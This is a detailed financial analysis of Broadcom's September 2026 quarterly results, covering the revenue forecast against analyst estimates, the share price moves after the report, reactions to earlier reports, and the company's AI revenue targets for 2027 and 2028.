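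Investors were comparing Broadcom with Nvidia before Broadcom reported its results. On the afternoon of September 2, the brokerage XTB wrote in *Nasdaq awaits Broadcom earnings. Can the company repeat Nvidia's success?* (2026) that Nvidia's shares had risen around 9% after its results. XTB expected Broadcom's outlook to matter more than its results for the past quarter.

Broadcom's forecast implied an 18% increase in revenue from the previous quarter, compared with 12% for Nvidia. But Nvidia did better against expectations. To match Nvidia's surprise in percentage terms, Broadcom would have had to forecast about $36.3 billion. Broadcom's own record implied a similar figure, $36.1 billion, so an investor using either standard would have been disappointed by about the same amount.

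The comparison with Nvidia is less useful as a guide to AI demand, because Nvidia earns a much larger share of its revenue from AI. Software and older chips made up 38% of Broadcom's forecast, and the shortfall was probably there. Broadcom's forecast for AI chips alone was 1.7% above estimates, about half of Nvidia's surprise.

### Analysts' views of the forecast

Most of the criticism was about expectations. *Broadcom AI Bonanza Keeps Growing, But AVGO Investors Want More* argued that the forecast had to be substantially above the consensus for investors to react positively, and that the shares fell more because of high expectations than because of any weakening in Broadcom's AI business. XTB (2026) similarly wrote on September 10 that expectations were so high that even a small miss was enough to make investors focus on the next three months. Britzman thought high expectations had been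 "met rather than blown away". He also thought near-term expectations were a little too high and warned that they could weigh on the next few sets of results.

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that investors were treating Broadcom a little unfairly. He said its main figures had roughly doubled in a year, and anyone who had predicted that a couple of years ago would have been called a fool. He describes the company's performance fairly, but his argument about the shares is weaker, because their price in September was no longer based on what people had expected two years earlier.

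Chris Versace, who manages TheStreet Pro's model portfolio, was more favorable, describing the forecast as "a touch ahead" of the consensus. The only drawback he saw in the report was the shift toward less profitable hardware. The portfolio held Broadcom shares, as did Britzman personally, so both had a financial interest in the stock. But Versace's more positive view of the forecast came largely from comparing it with the $34.68 billion average. The forecast was slightly below LSEG's figure.

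Bank of America, Barclays, Goldman Sachs and other firms kept their Buy ratings on September 2 or 3 despite the forecast, according to a list of ratings on Google. Such ratings usually cover a year or more, so an analyst could find one quarter's forecast disappointing without changing the recommendation.

### Estimates since September

By early December, analysts' average estimate for fourth-quarter revenue was about $34.9 billion, down from LSEG's $35.03 billion before Broadcom's forecast. That drop closed a little over half of the gap between the analysts' estimate and Broadcom's. Some of it may come from comparing figures from different data firms, since Britzman's figure from LSEG was already $34.9 billion on September 3.

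The small reduction suggests that most analysts thought Broadcom's forecast was roughly right and expected the company to beat it slightly, as usual. If revenue exceeds guidance by the same percentages as in the previous three quarters, Broadcom will report $35.0 billion to $35.2 billion on December 9. That would beat the December average and at least match the September average, against which the forecast looked weak.

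## How the share price moved over the next day

Broadcom's shares fell 2.7%, from $367.77 at the close on September 2 to about $358 at the close on September 3. In between, they were down almost 7% at one point and up more than 2% at another. The S&P 500 index rose 1.1% on September 3, so the shares lost 3.8% relative to the market. Investors took the report badly, but Broadcom's shares often move that much in a day when there are no results.

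### The shares before the report

At the September 2 close, Broadcom's shares were up about 6% for the year and about a quarter below their June high. Other chip shares had done far better. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, ended 2025 at 7,083.13, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). It opened 2% lower on September 3, at 11,098.64, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数开盘跌2%，报11098.64点* (2026). That implies a September 2 close of about 11,325, up about 60% for the year. The Reuters report in The Standard attributed Broadcom's lag to worries about AI spending and to growing competition, including a recent deal between Google and the chip designer Marvell.

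The shares had risen just before the report, though. On August 27, the first trading day after Nvidia's results, they gained 4.5%, from $355.59 to $371.54, according to *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Stock Price Up 4.5%* (Rich, 2026). On September 3 they closed only about $2 above their price before that gain. This fits the view that Nvidia's forecast had raised hopes for Broadcom's, but other news also moved chip shares that week.

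### From the press release to the next day's close

The table shows the share price over 24 hours. Except for the September 2 close, most of the prices are approximate, calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Time (Eastern) | Change from September 2 close | Price | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept. 2, 4:00 p.m. | | $367.77 | Regular trading ends |
| Soon after 4:15 p.m. | almost −7% | $342 | Broadcom has published its results and forecast |
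| Soon after 5:00 p.m. | −4.6% | $351 | The conference call begins |
| About 5:40 p.m. | about 0% | $368 | Tan has given his longer outlook on the call |
| Later that evening | over +2% | $375 | |
| 8:00 p.m. | −0.8% | $365 | Extended trading ends |
| Sept. 3, 9:37 a.m. | −5.9% | $346 | Regular trading has just begun |
| About noon | −4.4% | $352 | |
| 4:00 p.m. | −2.7% | $358 | Regular trading ends |

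Broadcom's shares fell nearly 7% soon after the close, then rebounded to a gain of more than 2%, according to *美三大股指收涨！美股芯片巨头，重大发布！股价盘后巨震* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. They were down about 1% when the newspaper published the story at 8:14 p.m. Eastern time. INDmoney put the final extended-trading loss at 0.82%.

The rebound coincided with the call, on which Tan gave the AI revenue forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. These forecasts were the most important new information investors received between the low and the high. They are the most likely explanation for the rebound, though the timing doesn't prove it, since Tan and his colleagues discussed much else. From low to high, the shares rose by about 9% of their closing price, or roughly $160 billion in market value.

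The rebound didn't last. The shares were down 1.94% when German trading opened the next morning, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom Aktie schwach im Handel* (2026), published at 3:10 a.m. Eastern time. German exchanges measure changes in euros from their own previous close, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Minutes into regular US trading, Broadcom was down 5.9%, its biggest fall since August 14, according to 每日经济新闻's *博通股价下跌5.9%，创8月14日以来最大跌幅* (2026). By noon the loss was 4.4%, as Duprey reported, and at the close it was 2.7%, less than half of what it had been just after the US open.

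Reuters gave two different figures for the evening's extended trading. Its first report, by Rooprai, had the shares down over 3%, while the later version in The Standard had them down over 1% after "recouping some earlier losses". Both can be right, because they describe different moments.

### How reliable evening prices are

In *Liquidity Externalities and Adverse Selection* (2004), Michael Barclay and Terrence Hendershott found that Nasdaq shares in 2000 had about one-twentieth as many trades per hour in extended trading as in the regular session. The spread, the gap between the price a buyer pays and the price a seller receives, was three to four times as wide. This is partly because anyone offering to trade in the evening is more likely to deal with somebody better informed, and asks for a better price as protection.

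*Price Discovery and Trading After Hours* (2003) found that a single trade revealed more information after hours than during the day, since people who trade then are often better informed. But with so few trades, prices also contained more noise, or random movement that later reversed. They were less noisy just before the market opened than just after it closed.

Rich put Broadcom's average volume at about 25 million shares a day, or almost 4 million an hour in regular trading. One-twentieth of that hourly rate is about 190,000 shares, worth around $70 million, which is very little trading to set the price of a $1.8 trillion company. This is only a rough estimate for a quiet evening, because extended trading has changed a great deal since 2000. The evening of September 2 was certainly busier, because results attract traders.

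Broadcom's evening prices were a poor guide to the next day's close. The evening low was about 4 percentage points below the close, and the high was almost 5 points above it. The last evening price was off by about 2 points. The loss of just over 3% in the first Reuters report was closer, though probably by luck, because it reflected less information. The last evening price also gave no indication of the 5.9% loss the next morning.

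### The fall compared with the market

A market-adjusted return is a share's price change minus the change in an index over the same period. It removes the part of the move that would probably have happened without any news from the company. The closing figures in the table come from Veiga's (2026) Associated Press report, *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*.

| Index on September 3 | Broadcom | Index | Market-adjusted return |
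| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500, at the close | −2.7% | +1.1% | −3.8% |
| Nasdaq composite, at the close | −2.7% | +1.4% | −4.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, in the first minutes | −5.9% | −2% | −3.9% |

The adjustment matters because the rally had little to do with Broadcom. Veiga attributed it to falling bond yields and gains in large technology companies. US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller had also said he would be inclined to leave interest rates unchanged if new data showed inflation cooling. Such news tends to lift most shares, and without it Broadcom would probably have closed lower than it did.

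Subtracting the index's return assumes that Broadcom normally moves by the same percentage as the index, but chip shares usually rise and fall more than the market. If Broadcom typically moved 1.5 times as much as the S&P 500, the rally should have lifted it by about 1.7%, and the adjusted fall would be about 4.4%. Broadcom also belongs to all three indexes, so its fall slightly lowered the return of each, especially the semiconductor index, which has the fewest members. Both effects suggest that the table slightly understates the reaction.

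The early comparison with chip shares is rougher than the other two, because the index figure is from the opening and Broadcom's is from a few minutes later. Still, a general fall in chip shares could account for a third of Broadcom's opening loss. Nvidia closed 1.8% higher, but it had just announced that it was buying the AI company Hugging Face, so its gain is a doubtful guide to chip shares overall.

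The data company Snowflake rose 16.6% that day and the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise rose 5%, after both reported strong results and strong AI demand. These gains make it less likely that Broadcom fell because investors had turned against AI companies in general.

Broadcom's shares also lagged other chip stocks early the following day, September 4. About 20 minutes into trading, they were up 0.45%, compared with 3.01% for the semiconductor index, 3.40% for Marvell and 2.47% for Nvidia, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至3% 存储、光模块涨幅居前* (2026). Some investors may have needed more than a day to act on the report, so the one-day figures may leave out part of the reaction.

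### The market value lost

The shares fell 2.7%, or about $10 each. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom's AI Chip Report Card Arrives at 4:15 PM ET Today* (2026) put the company's value at $1.8 trillion on the morning of September 2, so a 2.7% fall is a loss of about $49 billion. Because the $1.8 trillion is rounded, the loss could be between $47 billion and $50 billion.

The revenue forecast was $0.23 billion below LSEG's average estimate, so the loss in market value was about 200 times the shortfall. Since a share's value depends on many years of profit, a fairer test is to suppose that Broadcom falls short by the same amount in every quarter from now on:

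- Each added dollar of revenue brings about 55 cents of operating profit under Broadcom's forecast, or 46 cents after tax at 16%.
- A shortfall of $0.23 billion a quarter is $0.92 billion a year, which would cost about $0.43 billion in annual profit.
- The share price on September 2 was about 28 times adjusted earnings, taking the third quarter's $3.32 a share as a yearly rate. At the same multiple, the lost profit is worth about $12 billion.

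Even a permanent revenue shortfall would explain only about a quarter of the loss in market value. If all the missing revenue were software, which brought in 84 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, the shortfall would explain $18 billion, still well under half of the loss. Investors must have been reacting to more than the shortfall.

Investors may have hoped for a forecast well above the average estimate, as Broadcom had given three times in a row. The lower margin forecast may also have made them expect less profit from each dollar of future sales. A 2.7% cut to their profit estimates for every future year, with nothing else changed, should be enough to lower the share price by 2.7%. The longer outlook probably limited the decline, so the $49 billion fall in market value is the net effect of good and bad news.

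### Was it a large move?

A 2.7% change in a day is not unusual for Broadcom. The shares gained 4.5% on August 27, and the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *费城半导体指数跌超2%* that they were down nearly 5% in early trading on August 19. The fall on August 14 must have been about 5.9% or more, because the drop on September 3 was the biggest since then. Broadcom published no quarterly results on any of those three August days. News sites report large moves and ignore small ones, so these examples don't show how much the shares move on an average day, but they do show that moves larger than September 3's were common.

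The reaction was also mild for a results day. In June, the shares fell 12.59% after Broadcom's report, according to Duprey. The September reaction may have been milder because investors were already less optimistic, with the shares a quarter below their high and far behind those of other chip companies. The 3.8% fall relative to the S&P 500 is more notable than the raw figure, but it too is smaller than several of the August moves.

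Option prices give another way to judge the size of the move. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option is the right to sell it. Someone who buys one of each, with the fixed price equal to the current share price, makes money if the shares move far enough in either direction. The combined cost of the pair, as a percentage of the share price, is therefore a rough measure of the move traders expect, called the options-implied move.

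The fall on September 3 was almost certainly smaller than the move that option prices implied before the report. Sellers of options that cover a results day must charge for both an ordinary day's swings and the reaction to the results. After the moves in August and June, they are very unlikely to have priced in a move of less than 3%.

### The move options imply for December 9

Ahead of the December 9 report, option prices imply a move of about 10%, almost four times the September fall. Broadcom closed at $317.18 on December 4 (Hillerberg, 2026, *Options Defend Into the Print as Broadcom Drops 7.8% on the Week*), 14% below its September 2 close, after a further fall in November. A 10% move from there would take the shares to about $285 or $349 and change the company's market value by roughly $155 billion.

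A 10% implied move is an estimate of the average size of the move, so the actual change can be much smaller. If the possible moves followed a bell curve with an average size of 10%, a change of 2.7% or less in either direction would occur about one time in six. Option prices also tend to overstate the average move somewhat, because sellers want to be paid for the risk of a very large one.

Part of the 10% may reflect nervousness about chip shares in general. Broadcom fell 7.8% on December 4, Hillerberg reported, and AMD, another maker of AI processors, fell 8%. There were also 1.13 put options for every call, compared with an average of 1.06 over the previous 20 days. A higher ratio usually means that more investors are buying protection against a fall, though it doesn't show how large a fall they fear. Even if the shares rise by the full 10% after the report, they will still be below their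 closing price on September 3.

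## How the shares reacted to earlier results

Broadcom's shares rose 9.4% after its September 2025 report, fell about 11% after December's and fell 12.6% after June's. All three reports contained a revenue forecast above analysts' average estimate, so beating that estimate can't explain the different reactions. News about AI revenue in later periods fits the moves better, though three reports are too few to be confident.

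The table shows each forecast for the following quarter, with the average estimate in brackets where there is one. The revenue estimates are LSEG's, except for March's, which comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The AI estimate for June is Visible Alpha's.

| Report | Revenue forecast, $ billions | AI forecast, $ billions | Longer AI outlook | Next-day share move | Main reason reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
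| Sept. 4, 2025 | 17.4 (17.01) | 6.2 | Raised for fiscal 2026 | +9.4% | $10 billion order from a new customer |
| Dec. 11, 2025 | 19.1 (18.27) | 8.2 | $73 billion of orders to ship over 18 months | about −11% | Falling margins, few customers |
| March 4, 2026 | 22.0 (20.56) | under 10.8 | Over $100 billion in 2027 | not shown | not shown |
| June 3, 2026 | 29.4 (28.54) | 16.0 (16.36) | Over $100 billion in 2027, unchanged | −12.6% | AI outlook not raised |

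Any share move after the March report would do little to distinguish between the possible explanations, because all of the report's main forecasts were favorable. Besides the high revenue forecast, Broadcom expected an adjusted profit margin of 68%, compared with the 66% analysts had expected, and Tan told them he could see AI chip revenue passing $100 billion in 2027.

### September 2025: a large new order

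The shares were up 3.3% in extended trading on September 4, 2025, according to Reuters' *Broadcom rises after upbeat quarterly revenue forecast*. The next day they gained as much as 15% before closing 9.4% higher, at $334.89 according to Parameter (2025).

The revenue forecast was 2.3% above the estimate, but the bigger news was Tan's statement on the call that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI chips. Reuters' brief evening item did not mention the order, which may be why the gain it reported was so much smaller than the next day's. *Broadcom shares rally as $10 billion chip deal shows AI strategy paying off* (Singh, Sriram and Bajwa, 2025) cited Bernstein analysts who thought AI sales in fiscal 2026 could now be well over $40 billion, up from the $30 billion expected a quarter earlier. Tan also said he would stay as chief executive for at least five more years.

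Bloomberg Law's *Broadcom Rallies After Teaming Up With OpenAI on New AI Chip* (2025) identified the customer as OpenAI, citing people familiar with the matter, but Tan said in December that the order came from Anthropic.

### December 2025: how much did margins matter?

In December 2025, Broadcom reported quarterly revenue 3% above the estimate and gave a forecast for the next quarter 4.5% above the estimate. The shares rose at first that evening, then fell more than 4%, according to Benzinga's *Broadcom Slides 4% Despite Q4 Beat As Management Warns Q1 Margin Squeeze* (2025). The loss grew to about 11% the next day. Part of the loss reflected a wider market decline, as the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Nasdaq composite 1.7%, according to the website techdatorom. Relative to the S&P 500, Broadcom lost about 10 percentage points.

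Reuters' *Broadcom sees dip in quarterly margins due to AI, shares fall* (2025) focused on profitability. Spears, then chief financial officer, had said gross margin would fall by about one percentage point the next quarter because AI would make up more of revenue. Kinngai Chan of Summit Insights attributed the fall in the shares to lower margins on future sales of complete AI systems and to Broadcom's dependence on five customers for its AI orders. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said investors might worry that manufacturing costs at TSMC would limit what Broadcom could earn from custom chips. Benzinga added that Broadcom expected a sharply higher tax rate in fiscal 2026.

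A one-point fall in margin is too small to explain the 11% drop in the share price by itself. Broadcom's adjusted operating margin was about 66%, so losing one point would reduce operating profit by about 1.5%. For margins alone to justify the drop, investors would have had to expect operating margin to fall about 7 points and stay there. They may have feared the start of a long decline, but operating margin has held up since.

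The longer outlook was also less positive than the headline suggested. Broadcom expected to ship its $73 billion of AI orders over 18 months, an average of about $49 billion a year. In September, Bernstein had already mentioned "well over $40 billion" for fiscal 2026, so the orders mostly supported existing hopes. Tan also lowered expectations for revenue from the OpenAI deal, saying, "We do not expect much in '26."

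Investors had already priced in a lot of growth. Saxo's *When AI turns into hardware, margins matter* (2025) gave a closing price of $406.37 just before the report, about a third higher than before the September 2025 report.

### June 2026: a forecast left unchanged

Broadcom's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $22.19 billion. This was 0.4% below the average estimate of $22.27 billion in Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble*, but above the average of $22.07 billion in Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* (2026). Adjusted earnings were $2.44 a share, four cents more than expected.

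Broadcom forecast third-quarter revenue of $29.4 billion, 3% above LSEG's average estimate, but its AI revenue forecast of $16.0 billion was 2.2% below Visible Alpha's. Subtracting the AI estimate from the total estimate suggests that analysts expected about $12.2 billion from software and older chips. Broadcom forecast $13.4 billion, about $1.2 billion more, so the positive surprise was clearly outside AI. Investors seem to have given Broadcom little credit for it. They were partly right, since software and older chips later brought in about $0.5 billion less than Broadcom had forecast.

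Tan also kept his forecast of more than $100 billion in AI revenue for 2027. Investors had expected him to raise it, according to the Miami Herald's *Broadcom CEO unnerves AI backers by confirming company will focus only on chips*. An increase seemed plausible because Tan now expected to ship chips for more than 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, slightly more than he had previously forecast. New AI orders had also exceeded $30 billion during the quarter, nearly three times what Broadcom shipped, according to the call transcript from MarketBeat. Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies told Reuters that nothing had slowed down and that Broadcom "just didn't raise" the forecast.

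The shares fell more than 13% in extended trading. On June 4 they were down about 15% at their lowest and closed down 12.59% at $418.91, according to Disruption Banking's *Why Did Broadcom Crash 12% as AI Bubble Fears Return?* It was their steepest one-day fall in more than a year. BNN Bloomberg (2026) put the company's value before the fall at $2.268 trillion, so the loss at the close was about $286 billion. By June 9 the shares had lost another 5%, which suggests buyers did not see the first day's fall as an overreaction.

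Most explanations centered on high expectations. The shares had gained 38% since the start of the year, partly through a rally in the weeks before the report. Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown, quoted by Singh before the market opened on June 4, said very high expectations had met "a market that wanted perfection." Reuters also mentioned growing competition from Marvell, which had forecast more than $10 billion of custom chip revenue for 2029. But Marvell's shares also fell that day, as did those of AMD and the memory maker Micron, while Nvidia's rose slightly. The report may therefore have raised doubts about several AI chip suppliers, but it did not lead investors to sell all of them.

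Gross margin received much less attention than in December, although Broadcom expected a decline about three times as large. Neither of the outside commentators Reuters quoted on the evening of the report mentioned gross margin.

Explanations given after a share price falls should be read with some caution. In December, Chan blamed the fall on Broadcom's plan to sell complete systems, because of their low margins. Six months later, the Miami Herald linked a fall to Tan's confirmation that Broadcom would concentrate on chips alone. Investors may have had good reasons to dislike each plan at the time, but it is easy to find something in a long report that could have disappointed them.

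### Which part of the report fits the moves best?

The shares fell 2.7% in September 2026, which brings the number of share moves to compare to four. Each gross margin change is the difference between Broadcom's forecast for the next quarter and its margin in the quarter just reported.

| Report | Revenue forecast against estimate | AI forecast against estimate | Expected change in gross margin | AI outlook for later years | Next-day share move |
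| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | +2.3% | not shown | −0.7 points | raised | +9.4% |
| December 2025 | +4.5% | not shown | −1 point | little changed | about −11% |
| June 2026 | +3.0% | −2.2% | −3 points | unchanged | −12.6% |
| September 2026 | −0.7% | +1.7% | −2 points | raised | −2.7% |

The total revenue forecast explains the share price reactions least well. The two large falls, in December and June, followed forecasts well above the estimates, while the only forecast below the estimate led to a much smaller fall. Investors may still consider the total, but something else must have mattered more in those two months.

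Expected changes in gross margin match the share moves only a little better. Broadcom expected almost the same decline in September and December 2025, yet the shares rose after the September report and fell sharply after the December one. In September 2026, it expected a decline twice as large as in December, but the shares fell about a quarter as much.

The AI forecast for the next quarter looks like a more promising guide to how the shares react. They fell much further in June, when the forecast missed the estimate, than in September 2026, when it beat the estimate. But this compares only two reports, and the shares fell after both.

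Changes in the outlook for later years best match how the shares reacted. The shares did better after the two reports in which that outlook rose than after the two in which it stayed roughly the same. That would make sense, since most of a growing company's value comes from later years. The rebound during the September 2026 call, when Tan gave higher figures for 2027, also fits this pattern.

Even so, four cases are weak evidence. If the longer outlook had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two reports with a raised outlook had the two best share moves. Testing several explanations also raises the chance that one fits by luck. Calling December's outlook "little changed" is a judgment, since someone else could reasonably count $73 billion of orders as good news. The moves also include the effects of any other news that affected the shares on those days.

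### Do highly valued shares fall harder?

In *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, Skinner and Sloan (2002) looked for a similar pattern in thousands of US company reports from 1984 to 1996. They focused on growth shares, whose prices are high relative to the value of the company's assets in its accounts. Growth companies were at least as likely to miss earnings estimates as to beat them, and their shares fell unusually far when they missed. Skinner and Sloan concluded that investors had been too optimistic about these companies and corrected their mistake when the results came out. The torpedo effect, as it became known, was large enough to account for the whole gap in returns between growth shares and cheaper "value" shares.

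Later work disputes how general the effect is. Payne and Thomas, in *The Torpedo Effect*, examined 87,870 quarterly results from 1985 to 2006. They measured share moves relative to the market over three days around each announcement:

| Earnings compared with the latest analyst forecast | Average market-adjusted return |
| --- | --- |
| Missed by more than 3 cents a share | −2.0% |
| Missed by 1 to 3 cents | −1.4% |
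| Met, or beat by up to 2 cents | +0.1% |
| Beat by more than 2 cents | +2.1% |

After a narrow miss, about 40% of stocks still did better than the market. After accounting for the size of the surprise and differences between companies, Payne and Thomas found little evidence of an extra penalty for missing narrowly, even among high-growth companies.

They also argued that Skinner and Sloan's result came partly from faulty data. Skinner and Sloan's database had adjusted old earnings figures for share splits, which can put a company's earnings in the wrong category. If a company misses by 2 cents and later splits each share into ten, the adjusted miss is 0.2 cents, which rounds to zero, so the company appears to have met the forecast.

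Mashruwala, Mashruwala and Sarath (2010), in *Short-Sales Constraints, Investor Disagreement, and the Asymmetric Market Reaction to Earnings News*, used unadjusted data and still found the effect in growth shares. But they explained it by the difficulty of short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In their explanation, when short selling is difficult, pessimists can't easily push the price down, so optimists set it too high and bad news then brings it down sharply. Where short selling was difficult and investors disagreed strongly, shares fell 6.9% on average after bad news and rose 3.3% after good news, allowing for the size of the surprise. They found no such difference where short selling was easy.

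Broadcom is one of the world's largest companies and its shares are among the most heavily traded, so they should be easy to borrow. If this explanation is right, they shouldn't fall unusually far on bad news.

Skinner and Sloan's finding doesn't strictly apply to September 2026, because Broadcom's earnings beat the estimates, as they had in December and June before much larger falls in the shares. The disappointments were in forecasts, which the study did not test. Bilinski's *Beyond the street EPS surprise* gives some support for looking beyond earnings, since it found that surprises in other accounting figures help investors interpret growth companies' results.

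The broader idea, that high expectations leave shares more exposed to a fall, fits Broadcom better. The shares traded at about 52 times the annualized adjusted earnings in the December report before they fell that month, and at 49 times on the same basis before June's fall. In September 2026 they traded at only 28 times earnings, so there was less optimism to correct. A high price did not make a fall inevitable, though, since the shares rose in September 2025 after trading at about 45 times earnings.

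By December 4, 2026, the shares traded at about 24 times earnings on the same basis. If high valuations explain the large falls, a similar disappointment on December 9 should cause a smaller drop than June's did. But option prices imply a move of about 10%, so traders don't seem to think the lower valuation offers much protection.

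## The revenue outlook for 2027 and 2028 and what it implied for the share price

On the September call, Tan forecast AI semiconductor revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $230 billion in fiscal 2028, with adjusted earnings above $30 a share in 2028. Both 2028 figures were well above analysts' average estimates, while the 2027 figure was probably close to what analysts already expected. At the September 2 closing price, the shares cost about 12 times Tan's 2028 earnings forecast, which is cheap if Broadcom meets the forecast but expensive if it earns only half that much.

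### What analysts had expected

Tan's previous forecast for fiscal 2027 was more than $100 billion, so the new figure was up to 15% higher. For 2028, analysts had expected AI revenue of $180 billion on average, according to *Broadcom*, a research note from the Hungarian bank OTP. Tan's target was 28% above that. The average earnings estimate for 2028 was roughly $26.50 a share, according to *Broadcom's Stunning AI Chip Forecast Dwarfs Short-Term Revenue Miss*, an item in the brokerage iTiger's news feed. The earnings target was at least 13% higher.

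Some analysts were already more optimistic than average. In June, according to the market news service Newsquawk, KeyBanc thought it looked conservative to expect an additional $100 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028, on top of more than $100 billion in 2027. An investor who agreed would have found $230 billion good but not astonishing.

Coverage of the call gave no average estimate for 2027, but the figures for 2026 and 2028 allow a rough guess. Before the call, Broadcom had forecast $56 billion for 2026, and analysts expected $180 billion for 2028. Equal percentage growth in both years would put 2027 at about $100 billion, and equal dollar growth would put it at $118 billion. The new target is within that range.

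The 2027 target also looks modest next to Broadcom's recent growth. AI revenue would have to grow by about 12% a quarter from the $21.7 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 to total $115 billion over the following year. It grew by 54% in the third quarter, and Broadcom forecast 30% for the fourth. Reaching $230 billion in 2028 would then take growth of more than 20% a quarter, so on this path growth would slow sharply and then speed up again. Either the 2027 target is cautious or Broadcom expects most of that year's growth to come late. The second explanation would fit KeyBanc's expectation in June that customers would install most of their 2027 capacity in the second half of the year.

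Thuener said on the call that Broadcom did not intend to update the two-year outlook every quarter, according to StatementDog's transcript. Investors sold the shares in June when Tan left his 2027 forecast unchanged. If Tan says nothing new about the outlook on December 9, that will be weaker evidence of a problem than the unchanged forecast seemed to be in June.

### What the earnings target assumes about margins

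The calculation below checks the target of $30 a share against the revenue target. It uses Thuener's share count of 4.94 billion and tax rate of 16%. It assumes that interest costs stay at their third-quarter level and that sales of software and older chips stay at their forecast fourth-quarter level.

- Earnings of $30 a share are about $148 billion after tax, which requires an operating profit of about $179 billion.
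- Software and older chips would bring in about $52 billion a year, so total revenue would be about $282 billion.
- The operating margin would therefore have to be about 63%, compared with the 66% Broadcom forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026.

Tan's target allows the operating margin to fall by nearly 3 points, but each dollar of revenue added after the fourth quarter of 2026 would still have to bring in about 61 cents of operating profit. The fourth-quarter forecast implied only about 55 cents. At that rate, Broadcom would earn about $28.60 a share in 2028. It could make up the shortfall by buying back shares, since Thuener's share count excludes future repurchases.

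Analysts seem to have assumed higher margins than Tan's targets implied. If AI revenue matched his target instead of the analysts' average forecast, total revenue in 2028 would be about 22% higher, but his earnings target was only 13% above their estimate. Tan may have set the earnings figure low on purpose, as he said only that Broadcom would exceed $30 per share. Otherwise, the extra AI sales would be less profitable than the revenue already in analysts' forecasts.

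### Chips, memory and substrates

Tan said Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet its targets for both years. He also said that demand exceeded the 2027 target and that the company would work to improve supply. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what could raise the 2027 target, Tan joked, "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number." He then said that Broadcom tried to be conservative.

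Three supplies limit how many accelerators Broadcom can deliver: wafers made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, substrates, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with each processor. Broadcom buys the wafers mainly from TSMC, and its Singapore plant is meant to ease the substrate shortage. According to OTP Bank, Broadcom had already announced in early March that it had secured memory and advanced TSMC capacity for 2026 to 2028. Its assurance in September that supply was in place was therefore not entirely new, but the revenue figures attached to it were.

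Customers face a separate shortage of ordinary system memory, which AI servers need and Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply. A customer that has its accelerators can't finish its servers without enough of this memory. CRN listed the shortage among the reasons for Broadcom's cautious outlook.

### The Samsung memorandum

In July 2026, five weeks before the call, Broadcom and Samsung Electronics agreed to work together more closely on memory and chip manufacturing. Fortune (2026) called the deal a contract worth more than $200 billion over five years, through 2030, but the companies' press release, in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026), called it a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records the companies' intentions and leaves binding orders for later, so the $200 billion is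 better read as a planned total than as firm orders.

The plan averages $40 billion a year, more than Broadcom's entire annualized cost of goods sold in the third quarter, which was about $30 billion. Broadcom would need that much from Samsung only if it expected its chip sales to grow enormously, in line with Tan's targets.

It is less clear how much the memorandum will help Broadcom meet those targets. Under the deal, Samsung would use its most advanced manufacturing processes, those of 2 nanometers and below. According to a report carried by Euronext, these processes were for Broadcom's next-generation communications chips, which move data at high speed. That could help the networking business, whose AI revenue Tan expects to grow as fast as accelerator revenue over the next few years. It wouldn't directly replace the TSMC capacity Broadcom needs for accelerators.

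The two companies also plan to collaborate on future HBM, which accelerators need. That collaboration may matter more for 2028, but neither the news reports nor the press release gave the split of the $200 billion between memory and manufacturing. The deal was public well before September 2, so it can't explain the share price movements after the results.

### Unfinished data centers

Even with enough chips, customers need somewhere to put them. Tan and the analysts spoke of "land, power and shell", meaning a site, an electricity supply and a finished building ready for equipment. These take a long time to arrange. Tan said that Broadcom checks which sites each customer will have ready before it includes an order in its outlook. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether site readiness was the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. Tan called it more than a big concern, because it determines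 when capacity becomes available, but said that chips, substrates or memory could each become the bottleneck at different times.

Tan's worry was that customers might not install chips on time, which is a different risk for investors than a chip shortage. If Broadcom runs short of substrates, it sells the chips later to customers who are still waiting for them. If it ships chips that a customer can't use yet, it generally still records the revenue on delivery. The customer then has expensive chips in storage and a good reason to order fewer next time. Broadcom could therefore meet its 2027 target and fall short in 2028.

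Tan's caution reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Broadcom can check a customer's construction plans, but it doesn't control the builders or the power companies.

### How much revenue is there in a gigawatt?

AI companies often measure large computing projects by the electric power the equipment draws, in gigawatts. On the call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the projects Tan had described and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Broadcom's AI revenue targets for the two years total $345 billion, or about $11.5 billion for each of the 30 gigawatts.

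Rasgon had worked out almost the same figure and found it low, since competitors had suggested about $40 billion. Tan took this partly as a compliment, saying it supported his claim that custom accelerators cost less than half as much as GPUs. But he said that dividing $350 billion by 30 gigawatts was misleading, because the 30 gigawatts were what his six customers wanted, and he did not expect all of it to go into production within the two fiscal years. He was confident of shipping about $350 billion of chips in that time, whether or not customers had deployed all 30 gigawatts.

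Later in the call, Tan told Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho that Broadcom's revenue was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $345 billion would correspond to only about 12 to 17 gigawatts, or roughly half of the 30. Tan had told Rasgon that he expected "somewhat less" than 30, which suggests a smaller shortfall.

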